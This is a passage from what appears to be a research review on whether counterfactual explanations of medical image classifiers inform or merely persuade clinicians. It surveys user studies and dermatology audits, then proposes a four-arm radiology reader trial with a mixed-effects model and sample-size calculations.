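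Many of the correct answers needed little understanding. A question might describe three employees who differed only in occupation, next to a table listing the model's confidence for each occupation. When the feature was a category such as occupation, about nine in ten or more of participants' written reasons for correct answers described matching the question to an example, without mentioning any general pattern. The group that was shown no explanations had no examples to match the questions to.

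Some questions did require participants to go beyond the example, and participants found these harder. One participant had seen how pay affected the model's confidence for a sales representative, and would not assume that it had the same effect for a laboratory technician. The participant lost points for this caution because the model was a logistic regression, in which pay pushed the prediction the same way for every job. The same caution would be sensible with a neural network that reads X-rays. A radiologist who has watched one mass fade has also seen a single example, and has to decide how much it reveals about the next patient.

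Participants learned what raised the model's confidence, but the experiments gave them no feedback on whether its predictions were correct. Their greater understanding was therefore not evidence that the model deserved more trust. The researchers left the effect on people's decisions to future work.

### What readers infer that the explanation does not state

A counterfactual may also lead people to conclusions it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from seven measurements. According to one counterfactual, the model would have predicted low risk if the person's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index 30.

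For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For counterfactuals, that statement was about how changing the measurements would affect the prediction, so judging it was a simple form of counterfactual prediction. The other statement was about how important the two listed measurements were. A counterfactual gives no information about their importance, because a different pair of changes might have altered the prediction just as well.

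With counterfactuals, 53% of participants judged the first statement correctly, and 39% recognised that they could not infer the second. With 200 people, 39% is not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The researchers used simple models whose workings they could check, so the explanations were perfectly faithful, and the mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

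Other explanations were easier to understand but more misleading. With a chart showing how the prediction changed with two measurements, 85% of answers about the stated information were correct, compared with 68% for a bar chart of each measurement's importance. But participants were significantly less likely to recognise the limits of either chart than those of a counterfactual. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people also read too much into explanations they find easy to understand. Alternatively, people who find an explanation confusing may choose "cannot infer" more often. That answer would be wrong for statements about information the explanation gave and right for statements that went beyond it, so counterfactuals could seem less misleading even if nobody had understood their limits.

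Across the four kinds of explanation, people who wrongly inferred unstated information were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing, so confidence did not indicate that a person understood what an explanation left out.

Viewers may draw similar unsupported conclusions from a video of a shrinking mass. The video shows that one set of changes lowers the score, but they may infer that the mass was the main reason for the prediction, or that nothing else in the image would have been enough to produce it. Radiologists know far more about chest X-rays than these participants knew about disease risk, but that knowledge is not enough to determine what they can conclude about a classifier from a single altered image.

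### Dermatologists who audited skin classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined many images to learn more than a single one could show. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audits five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two from consumer smartphone apps. A shorter account, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), followed in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

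For each photograph, an image generator produced two counterfactuals, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The generator may make some changes to every image, and comparing the two counterfactuals with each other, instead of with the original, guards against mistaking those changes for features the classifier uses. The team also modified an existing method so that the generator would learn to change only features that moved the classifier's score in the intended direction. The team discarded pairs that did not produce the intended predictions or had visible flaws.

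Two blinded dermatologists then reviewed the image pairs independently and in random order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and listed the features that differed. Across thousands of counterfactuals, the researchers counted how often each feature differed and noted whether it was stronger in the malignant or the benign version.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually went with a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm when it scored images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. The audit also found that classifiers used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A saliency map could hardly have revealed the dependence on colour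 balance, because colour balance affects the whole image.

This is good evidence that counterfactuals can help experts learn about a model, but the conditions were very different from those in a clinic. The dermatologists had no diagnosis to accept or reject, so a persuasive picture could do little harm. Each dermatologist only described differences, and the researchers combined the descriptions into an account of the classifier. A clinician who sees one video for one patient has to do both. DeGrave and colleagues caution that the counts depend on what people can see, so a subtle change with a large effect on the classifier could rank low.

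In a later audit, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* (2024), researchers generated images in which one feature at a time became stronger or weaker. They did this for eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph. Their wider panel included social scientists as well as clinicians, because a classifier may respond to features that reflect patients' circumstances rather than their disease. The panel was asked to propose hypotheses for later research, so its interpretations still need testing.

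### Checking an audit against known answers

Nobody knew beforehand which features the five skin classifiers used, so the dermatologists' findings could not be checked against a known answer. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, made such a check possible for a similar audit by training control classifiers to detect a single known feature. Their image generator had a separate setting for each of seven features on a standard melanoma checklist. They increased one setting at a time and measured how each classifier's score changed. The test did not depend on clinicians' interpretations, so it shows whether the method finds the right feature but not whether a clinician would.

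The first version failed the team's own test. One control was supposed to detect a blue-white veil, a hazy patch over the lesion, but the audit found that it responded more to blood vessels and pigmentation. The control itself was at fault. Veils were so rare in the 33,126 images that the group chosen for having more veil differed from the comparison group much more in blood vessels than in veil, so the classifier had apparently learned the wrong feature.

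The team then paired training images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six. The audit identified the intended feature in all 16 new controls, which covered four features. Testing with concept activation vectors, an established method that does not alter images, identified it in 11. When a separately trained network supplied the labels, the audit succeeded for all 12 controls the team could test, which covered three of the four features.

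However, 18 classifiers trained on scrambled labels also produced statistically significant responses, and sometimes ranked features in a way that would have looked like a real finding. Only the size of the responses distinguished classifiers trained on real labels from these controls. The 21 melanoma classifiers in the main comparison passed this stricter check. Increasing pigmentation raised the scores of all 21, by about four times as much as in the scrambled-label classifiers after adjusting for differences in scale.

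This supports the finding by DeGrave and colleagues that skin classifiers rely on pigmentation, but some of the response may have been to blue-white veil. Turning up the pigmentation setting also produced more veil, and by a second network's measurements it changed the veil more than the pigmentation. A dermatologist comparing two such images would also have difficulty telling which feature moved the score, because several change together.

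### Finding a false cue without being told what to look for

False cues can seriously impair a classifier's performance. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, surgeons' ink markings on the skin raised a certified classifier's melanoma scores, and the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

A clinician who suspects that a model relies on ink could check by comparing its predictions for marked and unmarked skin. Discovering the problem without a prior suspicion is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training images to create models that verifiably relied on them, then tested three types of explanation: maps of important regions, measures of sensitivity to a named concept, and rankings of the most influential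 training images. None was effective when the user did not know what the cue was, and they did particularly badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

Maps of important regions also gave false alarms, making models appear to rely on a cue they did not use. A study that included only faulty models would miss this problem, because a reader who distrusted every model would score perfectly. Researchers need to include sound models and calculate d′ as they would for individual predictions. A reader who flags 70% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 0.78. An explanation that raised both rates without raising d′ would only have made the reader more suspicious.

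*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this result, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It also proposes a way to compare all kinds of explainer on the same scale. But even if a computer finds a reliable difference between the explanations of faulty and sound models, a clinician may overlook it.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which might do better with cues that affect the whole image. If a classifier relied on blur, a counterfactual could show the background becoming sharper, whereas a map could not mark the blur in any one place. This would work only if the generator could reproduce the blur accurately, and a decoder that softens every image might hide the difference.

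A generator can also make the same change to every image. When Kelly and colleagues tested an established GAN method on brain scans and skin photographs, the counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did. They think the generator had learned a shortcut, possibly because the classifier relied on one. Their own method, which they have not yet tested with clinicians, uses no generator and lets the user choose the region to alter. A clinician could use it to check whether changing the area around a chest tube is enough to flip the prediction.

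### Whether understanding leads to better decisions

A clinician who can predict a model's output perfectly may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier reports pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest tube or air at the edge of the lung. Of 100 such reports, 50 come from patients with tubes, and 30 of those are right because the air is still there. The other 50 come from patients without tubes, and 45 are right. A radiologist who has understood the classifier knows that its reports are less reliable when there is a tube.

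If the radiologist rejects every report for a patient with a tube and accepts the rest, they accept 60% of the right reports and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.10. The explanation has clearly informed them. But they make only 65 correct decisions, while someone who accepted all 100 reports would make 75. Reports for patients with tubes are less reliable but still more often right than wrong, so rejecting them all means rejecting more right reports than wrong ones.

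The radiologist would do better to treat the tube as a reason to re-examine the edge of the lung. What they see there can separate the 30 correct reports from the 20 wrong ones, which knowledge of the classifier cannot do. The benefit depends on how well they read the X-ray and whether they have time for a second look. The study of Latent Shift videos did not test whether noticing the classifier's reliance on chest tubes helped the radiologist judge individual patients.

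Changes in understanding also did not match changes in behaviour outside radiology. In the insulin study, contrastive rules slightly improved understanding but did not measurably improve decisions. In the house-price experiment, interval counterfactuals increased reliance on the model but did not significantly improve participants' ability to predict it.

A picture can also improve a diagnosis without teaching the clinician anything about the model, as the hand-drawn boxes on chest X-rays seem to have done for rib fractures. A clinician could benefit from a counterfactual in this way and still fail every prediction test, so poor scores would not prove that an explanation was clinically useless.

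*Fool Me Once?* accepts that how well people predict a model's output on unseen cases may be the closest measure of full transparency. But it argues that this test doesn't work well in radiology outside simplified problems, because the predictions are too nuanced and the explanations too complex and specific to each finding. A chest X-ray classifier may weigh thousands of faint features across many possible findings, so a radiologist who guesses its output will mostly give their own diagnosis. They will score well whenever the classifier is accurate.

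The objection is strong when radiologists are asked to predict everything a classifier does, but weaker when the question is about one finding and one cue. Researchers could show radiologists two versions of an X-ray that differ only in whether there is a chest tube, and ask which will get the higher pneumothorax score. The radiologists' own diagnosis would not help, because the lungs are the same in both, and researchers could check the answer by running the classifier. Rahman and colleagues' controls show that researchers can train medical classifiers to rely on a chosen feature, and the failed veil control shows why they must check that the training worked.

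Such a test would cover only errors with an identifiable cause. A radiologist could learn to recognise when a classifier is relying on chest tubes and still accept its false finding of a mass where a rib crosses a blood vessel.

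## A trial that could separate the two effects

Each existing study lacks something needed to separate the two effects. The reader study of Latent Shift videos used predictions known to be right or wrong, but its radiologists never saw a prediction without an explanation. *Fool Me Once?* included predictions without explanations but did not test counterfactuals. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) randomly assigned people to four conditions to test whether a heat map's correctness matters, but its main outcome was how well they predicted the AI's answers, not whether they noticed its mistakes.

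A single reader study could combine the missing parts. In the design proposed here, 30 radiologists would judge 120 chest X-rays that a classifier has labeled "mass" or "no mass". They would see each prediction with four different displays, and the researchers would know which predictions were wrong.

### Four displays of one prediction

Each display is one arm of the trial, and each arm adds one ingredient to the arm before it.

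| Arm | AI prediction | Outline around the region that changes | Video of the altered X-ray | Classifier that steers the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | Yes | No | No | – |
| 2. Mark | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| 3. Placebo | Yes | Yes | Yes | A separate classifier |
| 4. Counterfactual | Yes | Yes | Yes | The classifier that made the prediction |

The total effect of the counterfactual is then the sum of three differences:

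$$\text{counterfactual} - \text{prediction} = (\text{mark} - \text{prediction}) + (\text{placebo} - \text{mark}) + (\text{counterfactual} - \text{placebo})$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of telling radiologists where to look. The second estimates the effect of showing them realistic images of disease appearing or fading at that spot. The third estimates the effect of information about the model, because the two videos differ only in which classifier guided their generation.

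The outline already provides some of that information. If the classifier has mistaken an implanted port for a mass, an outline around the port is enough to reveal the error. The third bracket therefore covers only what the video shows beyond location, so the trial should also report the total effect.

All three displays with an outline need to point to the same place. Otherwise, the separate classifier might change a different part of the lung, and the second bracket would mix the effect of the picture with the effect of a new location. The researchers could take the outline from the real counterfactual and keep the changes in both videos inside it. The trial then could not test cues that affect the whole image, such as brightness, for which counterfactuals may have their greatest advantage over a mark.

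Latent Shift is well suited to making the placebo because one autoencoder can serve many classifiers. Cohen and colleagues used the same autoencoder to explain two classifiers' predictions of an enlarged heart, and found that one classifier seemed to rely mostly on one side of the heart while the other seemed to use both sides. A classifier with scrambled weights would be a purer placebo, but its videos might not show anything that looks like disease. Videos made with a second working classifier should at least show a change in something that resembles a mass.

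The trial would need a new second classifier. Only one of the three classifiers that Cohen and colleagues used could report a mass, and its training data included the datasets used to train the other two. A classifier trained on X-rays from other hospitals would be more independent.

### Matching the two videos

The third bracket is meaningful only if the videos are equally realistic and change the X-ray by similar amounts. Cohen and colleagues set the size of the change by the classifier's score. But two classifiers may respond differently to the same visible change, so the mass could vanish in one video and barely fade in the other even if both scores fall equally. Matching the amount of visible change inside the outline would be better.

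A separate panel of radiologists could then check whether the two videos of each X-ray match. They would watch both, unlabelled, and say which looked more realistic and which changed more. Ilanchezian and colleagues analysed their realism test by method, disease and the grader's expertise. In this trial, the researchers would also need to break down the panel's answers by whether the prediction was right, and to state in advance how large a deviation from an even split they would accept.

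A visibly odd placebo would bias the comparison. Suppose any realistic video raises radiologists' confidence in a prediction by seven percentage points, and the real counterfactual adds no information. If smudges in the placebo cut its effect to two points, researchers would attribute two points to the picture of disease and five to information about the model. The error would be worse if the smudges appeared mostly in placebo videos for correct predictions. Radiologists would then doubt correct predictions more with the placebo, and the real video would seem to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

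A less obvious problem with a good placebo is that the second classifier has also learned to find masses, so its video may work as a second opinion. When the first classifier makes a mistake that the second does not share, the placebo may show almost nothing convincing fading away, which is a useful warning to the radiologist. The third bracket could then be zero or negative even though the real counterfactual is informative. The researchers cannot solve this by using only cases where the classifiers agree, because that would exclude errors peculiar to the first classifier, which its counterfactuals are best placed to expose. They could instead report results separately for cases where the classifiers agree and cases where they disagree.

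The three brackets add up to the total, but they measure the separate effects of the ingredients only if the ingredients do not interact. For example, a radiologist who has already rejected a prediction because the outline surrounds a port has little left to learn from the video, although the same video might have been very informative without the outline. The trial cannot determine whether the ingredients interact, because any video also shows where the change is.

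### Cases and answers

Of the 120 predictions, 84 would be right and 36 wrong, with each group split equally between reported masses and reported all-clears. The wrong predictions would therefore be 18 false positives and 18 false negatives. Cohen and colleagues tested only false positives, in which the video removes something. In a false negative, the classifier has missed a mass, so the video must add one. A radiologist might compare the patient's faint shadow with the generated tumour and feel reassured, or might start to suspect the shadow.

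The researchers should use a random sample of the classifier's errors. If most of the errors involved ports, the counterfactual would look very informative, and if most involved ribs crossing blood vessels, it might look useless. The researchers also need a reference standard, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, that is better than another reading of the same X-ray, with follow-up for patients who seem to be clear.

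The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding advice on reader studies. The advice covers software that marks suspicious regions, not software that makes a diagnosis, but most of it applies equally well here. It recommends that the clinicians who establish the correct answer for each case should not also be readers in the study.

For each X-ray, the radiologist would first decide alone whether to report a mass and state the probability that there is one. The AI prediction and its display would then appear, and the radiologist would answer both questions again. The FDA similarly suggests asking for a clinical decision and then a rating, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, collected both for every case.

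By asking about the patient rather than the AI, the researchers can calculate how likely the radiologist thought the AI's answer was before and after seeing it, without drawing attention to the AI in advance. If the classifier reports a mass, the radiologist's stated probability of a mass is also their probability that the classifier is right. If it reports none, the researchers subtract the stated probability from 100%.

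Payment should depend on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, so that radiologists earn the most by reporting honest probabilities. *Fool Me Once?* doubled the pay of the top 20% of participants. That encourages effort, but if participants reported probabilities it would also encourage gambling, because a radiologist expecting an average score could reach the top group only by reporting extreme ones.

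### Showing the same X-ray four times

If every radiologist sees every X-ray in all four arms, the trial can compare each radiologist's answers to the same image across arms. The FDA notes that having all readers read all cases gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It also recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same image, so that readers forget it.

The trial would therefore need four sessions over at least 12 weeks. The researchers would divide the X-rays into four groups and rotate them through the four arms, so that every session includes all four arms and each group changes arm from one session to the next. Different radiologists would start at different points in the rotation. Each radiologist would make 480 readings in all, as many as each made in the Latent Shift study. At 90 seconds per reading, each session would last three hours.

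Four weeks may be too short for radiologists to forget a vivid video of a tumour. If their unaided answers improve from one session to the next, they are probably remembering the images or learning from the displays.

Knowledge about the model is harder to confine to one arm. Once a radiologist has learned from a counterfactual that the classifier confuses ports with masses, they will use that knowledge in every arm, which will make the arms more alike. *Fool Me Once?* limited this by letting participants believe that each display came from a different AI model. The proposed trial could instead show each arm as a separate block and analyse the first block on its own, since no earlier display could have influenced it. With only 30 X-rays per radiologist, this would be a rough check.

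### The statistical model

Let *q* be the probability that radiologist *r* gives, after seeing display *a*, to the AI's answer on X-ray *x*. Let *C* be ½ if the AI is right about that X-ray and −½ if it is wrong. A mixed-effects model, which combines average effects with random variation between radiologists and between X-rays, is

$$q_{rxa} = \mu + \beta_a + (\gamma + \delta_a)\,C_x + u_r + u_{ra} + s_{ra}C_x + v_x + v_{xa} + \varepsilon_{rxa}$$

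When clinicians see only the prediction, *μ* is their average confidence and *γ* is the gap between their confidence in right and wrong predictions. For each other display, *β* is the change in average confidence and *δ* is the change in the gap. Persuasion raises *β*, and information raises *δ*.

The *u* and *s* terms allow radiologists to differ in how confident they are, how far each display moves them, and how much it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Nicolson and colleagues found large differences among their clinicians, so a model without these terms would make the results look far too certain. The *v* terms allow for differences among X-rays, because some predictions are more believable than others and some videos more striking. The remaining variation is random error, *ε*.

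The primary outcome is the interaction between display and AI correctness, which is *δ* for the counterfactual minus *δ* for the placebo. The secondary outcome is *δ* for the counterfactual alone, which is the information effect of the whole display. If the researchers fit the same model with a probit link to decisions to accept or reject, the corresponding terms give the changes in d′ and *c* for a typical radiologist and X-ray.

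### What the results could look like

The table gives invented results for five possibilities. Each cell shows the average confidence, in per cent, first in right predictions and then in wrong ones.

| Effect | Prediction | Mark | Placebo | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 80 / 45 |
| Information from the location alone | 75 / 50 | 80 / 45 | 80 / 45 | 80 / 45 |
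| Persuasion by the picture | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 82 / 57 | 82 / 57 |
| Both information about the model and persuasion | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 82 / 57 | 87 / 52 |
| Neither | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 |

A trial with only the first and last arms could distinguish information from persuasion, but it could not identify the source of either. The first two rows, for example, have identical results in those arms. In the second row, however, a plain outline would help radiologists as much as the video, at much lower cost and without a generated image of a tumour.

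When both effects are present, confidence rises by 12 points for right predictions and by two for wrong ones. For wrong predictions, the picture raises confidence by seven points through persuasion, and information about the model lowers it by five. A researcher who looked only at wrong predictions might therefore conclude that persuasion was negligible.

If a radiologist lost confidence in a correct prediction because the classifier had reached it for a bad reason, that would count against the counterfactual, as in the Latent Shift study. Short comments from the radiologists after each reading would help identify such cases.

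The trial would also detect persuasion more easily than information. If the ratings are independent, the average of two changes has half the standard error of the difference between them. A display that persuades and informs equally could therefore produce a significant change in average confidence and a non-significant change in the gap. The researchers could conclude that a counterfactual persuades without informing if the confidence interval for the gap excluded any information effect large enough to matter.

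### How many radiologists and X-rays

The gap of 0.11 points in the Latent Shift study is a natural starting point. Its standard deviations describe how much a radiologist's rating of the same X-ray changed between two displays, so the calculation is in paired ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95^2 + 1.06^2)}{0.11^2} \approx 1{,}310$$

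The trial would need about 1,310 pairs for right predictions and as many for wrong ones. If all pairs were independent, 20 radiologists could provide them by each reading 66 X-rays with right predictions and 66 with wrong ones in both arms.

They are not independent, and the correction is large. Suppose that the true gap varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that 5% of the variation in ratings comes from features of the X-ray that affect all radiologists alike. With *R* radiologists and *m* X-rays of each kind, the variance of the estimated gap is then about

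$$\frac{0.04}{R} + \frac{0.10}{m} + \frac{1.89}{Rm}$$

Adding X-rays shrinks the last two terms but not the first. The table shows how many X-rays of each kind the trial would need.

| Radiologists | To detect a gap of 0.11 points | To detect a gap of 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | About 33 |
| 40 | About 270 | About 21 |
| 60 | About 150 | About 18 |

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) also shows how much the number of readers matters. Its example uses real accuracy data from five radiologists to plan a comparison of two kinds of MRI display for finding tears in the aorta. Six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three readers even 2,000 cases would be too few. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study whose results are meant to apply to readers in general. Their free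 software handles two displays at a time and could calculate how many readers and cases are needed to compare the counterfactual with the placebo.

With 30 radiologists and 120 predictions, 84 right and 36 wrong, the proposed trial could detect a gap as small as about 0.19 points. If one point on the five-point scale corresponds to 25 percentage points of probability, that is a gain of about five percentage points. If the true effect were zero, the confidence interval would extend about 0.13 points on either side of the estimate and would usually exclude a gain of 0.25 points. If reported masses and all-clears were analysed separately, the smallest detectable gap for each would be about 0.25 points.

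So this trial would probably miss an effect as small as 0.11 points, or under three percentage points of probability. Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to aim, ideally, for the smallest difference that matters clinically, and one this small probably doesn't. All of these numbers depend on two radiologists who compared videos with saliency maps. Ratings might change less between two similar videos, which would make the trial more precise. A pilot study should replace the assumptions before anyone recruits 30 radiologists. *Fool Me Once?* similarly based its sample size on simulations from several pilots.

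### What the design costs

A classifier that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually poor, and radiologists who notice will become more vigilant. The FDA warns that readers may change their behaviour when abnormal cases are more common than in practice, and it advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. That advice makes sense for a study meant to measure how much a device helps. A trial to test whether people recognise errors has to include errors, but its results cannot then be used to estimate the benefit to patients.

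The AI's errors may also lower radiologists' trust for the rest of the trial. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reviews research showing that trust in an automated system falls quickly after errors and often does not fully recover. Radiologists who become wary of the AI may resist a video that would have persuaded them in a hospital. Withholding feedback until the end would help, since they would then know only about the errors they caught themselves.

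If the AI were right 90% of the time, which is more realistic, each radiologist would have to read 324 right predictions per session instead of 84 to keep 36 wrong ones. An even split of 60 right and 60 wrong predictions would reduce the smallest detectable gap only from 0.19 to 0.18 points. *Fool Me Once?* also used an AI accuracy of 70%, to include enough errors without making the AI look too unreliable.

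Answering first has a drawback, because people tend to defend an answer they have given. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, had 20 Dutch radiologists assess CT scans for lung nodules before seeing AI recommendations. After seeing them, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in only 27 of 140 assessments, but changed their confidence in those nodules in 82. This is a good reason to measure probabilities as well as decisions, since a display may change a clinician's confidence without changing the diagnosis.

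The FDA raises the related concern that radiologists who know AI help is coming may read less carefully on their own, which exaggerates the benefit of the AI. Its remedy is to withhold the AI reading for some randomly chosen X-rays and tell radiologists this only after they have given their unaided answer. In the proposed trial, careless first answers should affect all four arms about equally, so they would bias the apparent benefit of the AI more than the comparison between displays. It would still be worth adding a small number of X-rays with no AI reading.

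The placebo also requires the researchers to mislead people, since its caption may be false if it says that the video shows what would change the AI's answer. In one precedent, Ewals and colleagues showed some radiologists nodule characteristics that seemed to come from the AI but had been supplied by two expert radiologists. An honest caption, such as "an altered version of this X-ray", would avoid the lie, but the trial would then test a weaker display than a real product might use.

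Telling participants in advance that some videos may not come from the AI would be a compromise. *Fool Me Once?* relied on a false description throughout. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, however, told participants before the relevant trials that real and AI-generated images would be mixed. The warning would make radiologists more suspicious of both videos, so the trial would probably underestimate persuasion.

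Afterwards, each radiologist should see which videos were placebos, along with the correct diagnoses. A general statement that some displays were misleading would not be enough, because a radiologist who had concluded from a placebo that the classifier uses the edges of a mass might go on believing it, and might apply that belief to similar software at work.

### Eye movements and reading time

The answers would show whether a display changed a radiologist's mind but not how. Eye tracking could show whether the radiologist went back to the original X-ray after the video or decided while looking at the generated image. It could also show whether the outline and the videos make radiologists search the rest of the lung less thoroughly. This matters most for false negatives, where the mass may lie outside the outline.

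*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* shows that such measurements are feasible with clinicians. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. Their eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesions were complex. The researchers interpret the pauses as a sign of mental effort, but that effort can come from checking the evidence or from being confused by it. In the proposed trial, more looking would count as useful only if it accompanied better judgement.

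Reading time is easier to record and could show whether a benefit comes only from spending longer on the case. If radiologists spend as long on the placebo as on the counterfactual, extra time cannot explain a difference between the two. Explanations did not significantly slow people down in the study by Nicolson and colleagues, where estimates took 17.2 seconds on average without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them.

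However, researchers should not adjust the main result for reading time. Reading time depends partly on the display, and an explanation may help by prompting a second look.

### What only routine care could show

Radiologists in a reader study know that accepting a false all-clear harms no patient. They also have to watch every video, whereas in a busy department they might never open one. A counterfactual that informs radiologists in the trial could therefore have no effect in a hospital.

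The usual next step is a small study in which the decisions affect real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for what such studies should report, based on input from 151 experts in 18 countries. It covers safety, how people use the system, and how their performance changes with experience. A comparison group is optional, since these studies are usually too small to establish whether a system works.

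The experts also discussed how trust changes as clinicians use a system and find out whether it was right. A reader study without feedback cannot show this. Radiologists persuaded by a video in the first week might become more careful after a biopsy comes back clear, or careless after a long run of correct predictions. The final guideline has no item on trust or on how interpretable an AI's output is, because there was no accepted way to measure either. The experts saw this as a reason for more research and did not dismiss the subjects as unimportant.

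Showing clinicians a misleading video while they are treating patients would be hard to justify, so a study in routine care could compare the prediction, the mark and the counterfactual but would have to leave out the placebo. Only a reader study could isolate the effect of information about the model.

False all-clears are also harder to detect. If a radiologist accepts a false report of a mass, further tests usually reveal the error, but a patient who is wrongly cleared may not be tested again for months. The FDA calls the resulting distortion "verification bias." It would hide some of the most harmful effects of persuasion unless the researchers followed up a random sample of patients whom both the AI and the radiologist had cleared.
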